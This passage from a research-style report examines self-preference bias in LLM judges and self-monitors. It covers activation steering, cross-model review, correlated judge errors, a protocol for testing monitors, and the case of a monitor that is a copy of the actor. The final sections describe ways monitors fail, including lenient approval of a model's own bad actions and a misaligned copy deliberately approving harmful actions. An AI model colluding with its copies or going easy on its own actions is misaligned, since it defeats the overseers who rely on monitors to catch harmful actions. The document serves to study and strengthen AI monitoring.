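The researchers also restyled short programs without changing how the programs behaved. When the judge's own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, accuracy rose from 39 to 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed at 37 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Mahbub and Feng discarded the 2 percent of programs whose output had changed, and a developer using this method for code review would also have to check that the restyled code still behaves the same way. Their judges made every comparison in a new conversation, so it is unknown whether restyling a patch would make a model less lenient toward it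 when the patch appears in the model's own turn.

### Steering the judge's activations

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can try to alter the preference directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* with Llama 3.1 8B, which chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and the researchers treated the majority vote as correct. They called Llama's choice of its own summary justified if the majority agreed and unjustified if it didn't.

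In one method, they subtracted the average activations for biased votes from the average for unbiased votes. Adding the resulting steering vector while Llama judged a pair pushed it toward the unbiased pattern. In a second method, they searched for a vector that made the desired vote more likely. They compared both with preference training, which changes the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of votes that each method changed, so an ideal method would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the other two.

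| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors labeled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimized vector, authors labeled | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Preference training | 49 | 11 | 8 |

The average-difference vectors mostly made Llama vote for the other summary, whether or not it was better. The best optimized vector reversed nearly all unjustified votes, but also about half of the correct ones. Preference training was more selective, although the researchers appear to have trained and tested on the same examples. A written warning about self-preference didn't change any unjustified votes. The paper also reports that the warning reversed every justified vote for Llama's own summary. That entry may be a mistake,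 because the warning included an instruction to keep its own summary if that was better.

Even the 97 percent is a doubtful measure of success. When people checked the votes that the three-model majority had called unjustified, they agreed with the majority only 43.8 percent of the time. So Llama may have been right in many of those cases, and steering would then have made its verdict worse.

Steering and the dialectical training tested on role bias both require access to the model itself, so most developers who use a commercial model cannot use either method.

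### Using a different model

Using another company's model as the reviewer ensures that the model isn't judging its own work, but the replacement may be a worse reviewer. Song tested this on the 30 items from *Cross-Context Review*, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4, given only the work, had an F1 of 32.1, compared with 28.6 for Claude in a new session, but the difference was not significant. Claude did better on code (40.7 versus 29.8), and GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (40.7 versus 24.5). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude in either format.

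The benefit was clearer when Song combined reviewers that make different mistakes. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The 56.7 percent is also the result for the best of the possible pairings, and the worst found 44.7 percent.

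A different model also raises different false alarms. Using a keyword count, Song classified 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms as coming from gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist.

Whether a second model helps also depends on how good the first draft is. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review and revise both models' solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Review made GPT-5.5's drafts more accurate, especially when Claude was the reviewer. Neither model improved on Claude's drafts, because a reviewer sometimes rewrote a working solution into one that failed.

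Newer models have not made this problem go away. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models including GPT-6 Astra each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. A useful summary is Youden's *J*:

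*J* = share of wrong work rejected − share of correct work rejected.

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects work at random scores 0. None of the ten scored above 0.15. Replacing a lenient self-reviewer with a strict outsider can therefore change which mistakes the review makes without making it much more informative.

Data from GitHub show no sign that review bots are gentler with changes from their own products. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted the comments on each proposed change. Copilot averaged 2.35 on changes from its own product and 1.49 on those from others, Amazon Q averaged 8.08 and 4.94, and OpenAI Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. These counts don't show whether the bots catch as many faults in their own products' changes, because the changes themselves differed and a review with many comments can still miss a serious error.

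### Why adding judges has limits

A panel of models seems like a way to average out each one's bias, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. For *n* judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

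With 10 judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.21, the effective number of independent judges is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 4.8. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

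A judge also favors models that share its mistakes, because if it mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, it will approve that answer from any model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Replacing an agent's self-review with a review by a larger model from the same company may therefore leave much of the original problem in place.

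### Giving the reviewer new evidence

The models in *Verification Mirage* accepted an average of 71 percent of wrong answers about medical images, even in a new context with the author hidden. Hiding the answer as well didn't help much. When the researchers had a model answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79 percent of the time.

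Asking a narrower question worked better. When the model's two attempts disagreed, the researchers had a fresh copy of the model check the image for the specific detail in dispute, such as which side a finding was on, without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1 percent of the right ones. At these rates, the check would do more harm than good if fewer than about a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

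*VeriHarness* (2026) gives similar reasons why a model can usefully check another copy's work. The checker can compare several attempts, focus on one disputed claim, or look up a source that the author never opened. For a patch, the equivalent is running the tests, whose results don't depend on who wrote the code.

### Testing a self-monitor

A developer who wants a model to monitor its own work has to test it under the conditions in which it will run. Khullar and colleagues warn against relying mainly on other models' actions. A label test like those in Anthropic's system cards could miss the bias too, since changing the stated author doesn't put the work in the monitor's own turn. A better test has these steps:

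1. Have the current version of the agent carry out realistic tasks, and save its actions.
2. Establish which actions were good or bad with software tests or human review, not with the monitor's own opinion.
3. Ask the monitor to rate each action in the exact format planned for use, including the same earlier messages and the same treatment of hidden reasoning.
4. Rate the same actions in a new conversation to see how much the format matters.
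5. Choose the threshold on part of the data, and measure on the rest how many bad actions pass and how many good ones the monitor blocks.

The developer should repeat the test after changing the agent, the monitor or the prompt. Setting the threshold on the monitor's own actions avoids the mistake in the earlier threshold example.

The main difficulty is finding enough bad actions. If the monitor lets none of *n* bad actions through, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 2 percent takes about 150 bad actions with no misses. An agent that breaks one patch in 20 would have to write about 3,000 patches to produce that many bad ones. Harder tasks produce failures faster, but the monitor may perform differently on the easier tasks it sees in practice. Borrowing bad actions from other models would be even faster, but it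 would bring back the problem the test was meant to avoid.

### When the monitor is a copy of the actor

An untrusted monitor that runs in a separate context doesn't see the action in its own turn. But if it is a copy of the actor, it may still recognize the action as its own, and it has the same knowledge gaps. GPT-5, for example, missed a much larger share of the failures in its own programs than in other models'. If the model is misaligned, the copy might also deliberately approve an action it has identified as harmful.

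Khullar and colleagues draw two conclusions about such monitors. The first is that ruling out scheming doesn't rule out failures that look like collusion. The models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming, yet they were more lenient toward their own bad actions. A developer with good evidence that a model is honest still needs to measure how well it monitors itself.

This conclusion applies most directly to monitors that share a conversation with the actor. In a new conversation, the same models rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches. Khullar and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and suggest only that other failures of this kind might exist. GPT-5's results on failed tests are a plausible example, although ignorance may explain them better than favoritism.

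The second conclusion is that finding such leniency is not decisive evidence of scheming, because ordinary models show it too. How much the evidence should count depends on how common the leniency is without scheming:

odds of scheming after = odds before × P(leniency | scheming) / P(leniency | no scheming).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance that a model is scheming at 1 percent, and that a scheming model would be lenient toward its copies 90 percent of the time. If 1 percent of non-scheming models were lenient, seeing leniency should raise the developer's estimate to 48 percent. If 60 percent of non-scheming models were lenient, the estimate should rise only to 1.5 percent.

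Comparing formats can help a developer find the cause of a monitor's leniency. If the leniency disappears in a new conversation, it is probably self-attribution bias. If it remains, the developer can show the monitor the same fault in another model's work. If the monitor catches the fault there but approves it in a copy's work, ignorance is a less likely explanation. The leniency could still come from recognition or a preference for familiar text, and this comparison can't distinguish either from deliberate favor.
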